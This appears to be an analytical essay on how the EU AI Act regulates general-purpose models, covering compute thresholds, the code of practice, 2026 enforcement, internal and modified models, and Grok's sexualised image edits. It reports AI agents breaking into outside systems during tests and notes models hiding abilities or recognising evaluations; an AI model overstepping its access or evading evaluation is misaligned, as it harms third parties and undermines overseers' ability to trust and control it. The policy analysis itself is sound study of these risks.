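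DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token, so only that share counts in the formula for training compute. The Act also counts compute used for other work that improves a model before release, such as generating artificial training data. This additional compute would have to triple DeepSeek-V3's total for the model to cross the threshold.

DeepSeek-V3 still counts as a general-purpose model. The European Commission sets the threshold for this category at about 10^23 operations for models that can generate language (*EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*).

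### What providers have to do

Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as the European Commission explains. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. For models that do, Article 55 adds four duties:

- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
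- Assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from the model's development, sale or use.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

These duties cover hazards that the sectoral triggers miss. The harms listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include biological, chemical and nuclear incidents, hacking, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights and AI that escapes human control. The duties apply whether the model is used in a toy, a hospital or a chat assistant.

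Models that went on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). This transition period covers Llama 3.1 405B.

### The code of practice

Article 55 does not explain how to assess a systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must assess at least four risks for every model in the systemic-risk group:

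| Risk | What the code covers |
|---|---|
| Weapons | Making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks easier or more damaging |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large and sophisticated attacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

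The company first defines risk tiers by what a model can do. One tier for weapons might begin where a model can help a novice complete a difficult laboratory step. The company then works out how harm could occur, tests the model and estimates the risk, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model before release.

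The code treats deception as a possible cause of loss of control and as a problem for testing. Signatories must reduce the chance that a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. This duty is sensible because there is evidence that models can recognise tests, but nobody yet has a dependable way to fulfil it.

The code also requires a company to file a first incident report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

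By August 2025 more than 20 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A company that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55 but must find its own way to show that it meets them.

The code's weakness is that each company defines its own risk tiers and decides what risk is acceptable. For a pressure cooker, the law sets the safety requirements and a notified body examines the design. With an AI model, the company sends the AI Office a report and can put the model on sale without the office's approval.

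### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information, which included additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

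The summer's incidents soon dominated this work. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more. Uuk lists the Commission's questions, which cover the number of incidents, any effects in the EU, the changes the companies have made since, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

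The duty to report incidents has caused confusion. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that the Act may not have required. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. If companies report only when they are sure they have to, the AI Office could remain unaware of the near misses that would be most useful to it.

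On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It does not appear to have fined any company under Chapter V so far.

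### Compute as a measure of danger

The compute threshold misses some capable models, such as DeepSeek-V3. It used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but its base version beat Llama's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. If Llama's abilities were enough to justify the stricter duties, DeepSeek-V3's probably were too.

Better training methods let developers get more capability from each operation. A model can also perform better if it spends longer on each answer, but this extra computation takes place after training, so it does not count towards the training-compute threshold. Specialised models can also fall below the threshold and still cause concern. People worry about the protein model ESM3 because of its biological abilities, but training it took only about 10^24 operations.

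The threshold is also becoming too low to single out the most advanced models. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost roughly $14 million. That is modest for a large technology company, and the cost falls as chips improve. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

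The European Union anticipated this problem. The Act's recitals describe the figure as an "initial threshold" that should change with technology, with benchmarks to supplement it. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission made a review of the threshold a priority for 2026, but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. These priorities seem reversed, because if the Commission raises the threshold, more of the efficient or specialised models will fall below it, and the Commission will need good criteria to designate the dangerous ones.

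Compute is still useful as a first filter because a developer can calculate it before training ends and it is hard to reduce without changing the model. Benchmarks are closer to what legislators care about, but a developer can train a model to do well or badly on them. The case for the compute threshold therefore depends on the Commission's willingness to designate models that the threshold misses.

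### Models that stay inside the company

Chapter V applies to models that a provider places on the EU market. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary, calls this a structural loophole, because the models that escaped in the summer were in internal tests. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was also not public.

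The Commission has some basis for arguing that a developer that eventually sells a model must have managed its risks from the start. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's "development", and under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins when its main training run starts. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

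Lawyers doubted in October that the Act covers models a company has not released. Their objection is strongest for a model that is never released, because it may have no provider in the legal sense. It is weaker for an early version of a model on sale, because the developer's tests then form part of its risk assessment for that product. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents two lab incidents as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. Until a court decides, a company can reduce its legal risk by not releasing its most dangerous model, even if that model has internet access.

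Some American states deal with this more directly. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Both laws set a compute threshold ten times the EU's, so neither would cover Llama 3.1 405B.

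### Modified and downloadable models

A company that changes someone else's model can become a provider itself. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than training the model. Retraining Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens would require about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, or 1/156,000 of the compute used in its original training. Whoever did this would not become a provider under the guidelines, even though the modified model might answer questions that the original refused.

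The rule sensibly spares thousands of businesses that adapt models for harmless reasons and could not carry out a systemic-risk assessment. But it leaves only the original developer with duties under Article 55, and that developer cannot control the downloaded copies. Even if the Commission ordered it to withdraw the model, the copies would remain on other people's computers. The assessment before release therefore matters most for downloadable models, and it should test how the model behaves once someone has removed its safeguards.

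### Relying on developers' own tests

Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including figures on compute and test results.

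The code requires outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a company cannot find qualified ones or when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The company normally chooses and pays the evaluator.

The Commission can also run its own tests on a model if the provider's information is not enough or if it suspects a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets it demand access to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model, including everything the provider's employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the testers are doing. That would make it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and prepare the next model for them, though the model might still detect that it was being tested.

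These powers are stronger than those of METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, and the Commission can also impose fines. But it may not have enough staff to use these powers often. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported, before the powers took effect, that 40 people in the Office worked on AI safety. If tens of models cross the threshold, most will probably reach customers evaluated only by their developers.

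### The Grok images

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, xAI's Grok, to edit photographs of real women and girls. Grok replaced their clothes with bikinis or transparent fabric and posted the results publicly, often as a reply to the woman's own photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

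X first let only paying subscribers generate images in public replies, then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. In late January, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms.

The AI Act's existing triggers were of little help with intimate images made using Grok. Editing photographs is not a high-risk use in Annex III, and Grok is not sold as a safety component. xAI had signed the code's safety chapter, but the four risks that every signatory must assess do not include intimate images.

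The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act contained no ban on such systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, and that the Parliament included an equivalent.

### The test for the new prohibitions

Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. A company that breaches either can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum percentage under Chapter V.

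For companies that supply AI systems, the European Parliament and Council set out two alternative conditions in Article 5(1a). One is that generating the material is the system's intended purpose, as with a "nudifier" app. The other applies whatever the provider intended, and it has several parts:

1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such output reasonably foreseeable.
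2. The output is reproducible, which presumably means that users can get it repeatedly, not once by accident.
3. Users can get it without significant technical modification.
4. The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it and correct misuse that people observe or report.

A provider can therefore sell a system capable of making these images, as long as its safeguards work. Legislators explain in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* that the ban should not stop companies from developing the capability. They suggest measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

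Grok as it worked in early January seems to easily meet the second condition for images that exposed someone's body. Thousands of users were getting similar results from ordinary requests, and the safeguards did not prevent them. But the recitals exclude realistic images of partly undressed adults if they show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The new ban would therefore still allow many of the bikini images that caused the scandal, although other laws might cover them.

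It is less clear how reliable the safeguards must be. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the prohibited output, while the recitals accept measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood and match the state of the art. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts to get a prohibited image and succeed twice. The provider would probably pass under the recitals' wording, but an authority could argue from the article's wording that two successes are too many for a service with millions of users.

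Users of downloadable image models can often undo a model's safety training by adding a small file that someone else has posted online. This changes the model technically, but takes a few minutes and no expertise. Unless it counts as a "significant technical modification", the developer may have to show that its safeguards survive such files, which few developers can do at present. The recitals mention open-source releases only as something to consider when deciding how a provider should correct misuse.

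The ban is more precise than Article 55 because legislators named the forbidden output. They also made the ban depend on the provider's safeguards, so the provider can change its legal position only by making the product safer. However, no outside body has to test the safeguards before sale, and an authority may not learn that they are inadequate until victims complain.

### The case for regulating uses

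France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models while the EU was negotiating the Act. In a joint paper in November 2023, they argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, and proposed codes of conduct for the models. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, has compared a model to an electric motor, which can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argues that lawmakers can regulate each of those products but cannot make the motor safe for every use.

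Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, add a technical reason. A phishing email can look like a genuine message from a bank. Its link and its sender make it harmful, and the model that wrote the text may have no information about either. Testing the model therefore reveals little about its safety, so they would put more effort into defences such as email filters.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument when he vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill in 2024. He objected that it applied to the largest models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed the current law, which also starts with a compute threshold but focuses on transparency.

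Markus Anderljung, now a member of the Commission's Scientific Panel, and colleagues argued the opposite in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They gave three reasons to regulate the models themselves: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model often fail, and models spread quickly once someone steals or publishes them. A regulator may therefore identify a harmful use too late to control the model.

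Narayanan and Kapoor are right about phishing, and their argument also applies to hiring. Testing a model alone cannot show whether an employer will use it to rank applicants fairly, because the fairness of the ranking depends on the job, the instructions and the data. Chapter V of the AI Act would therefore be a poor substitute for the Act's rules on such uses.

But the argument assumes that the danger comes from a harmful use. In the Medicare breach, the use was harmless research into health spending, and the danger came from the agent's ability to break into a website and its failure to stop when it could not get the data. Ng's comparison to a motor in a blender does not fit this case, because a motor cannot act outside the machine it is built into.

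Using biological or chemical weapons is already a crime almost everywhere. Lawmakers still have to decide whether to act only against attackers or also require developers to make their models less helpful to them. Controls on DNA and chemicals can provide some protection, but a developer knows things about its model that a DNA supplier does not, and it can test the model before any attacker has access.

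The cost to small companies is a better argument against applying capability rules widely. The presumption in Article 51 currently affects companies that can spend millions of dollars on a single training run, and most businesses that build on their models have no duties under Article 55. That would change if the Commission began designating many smaller models, so it should have evidence of a specific dangerous ability before designating them.
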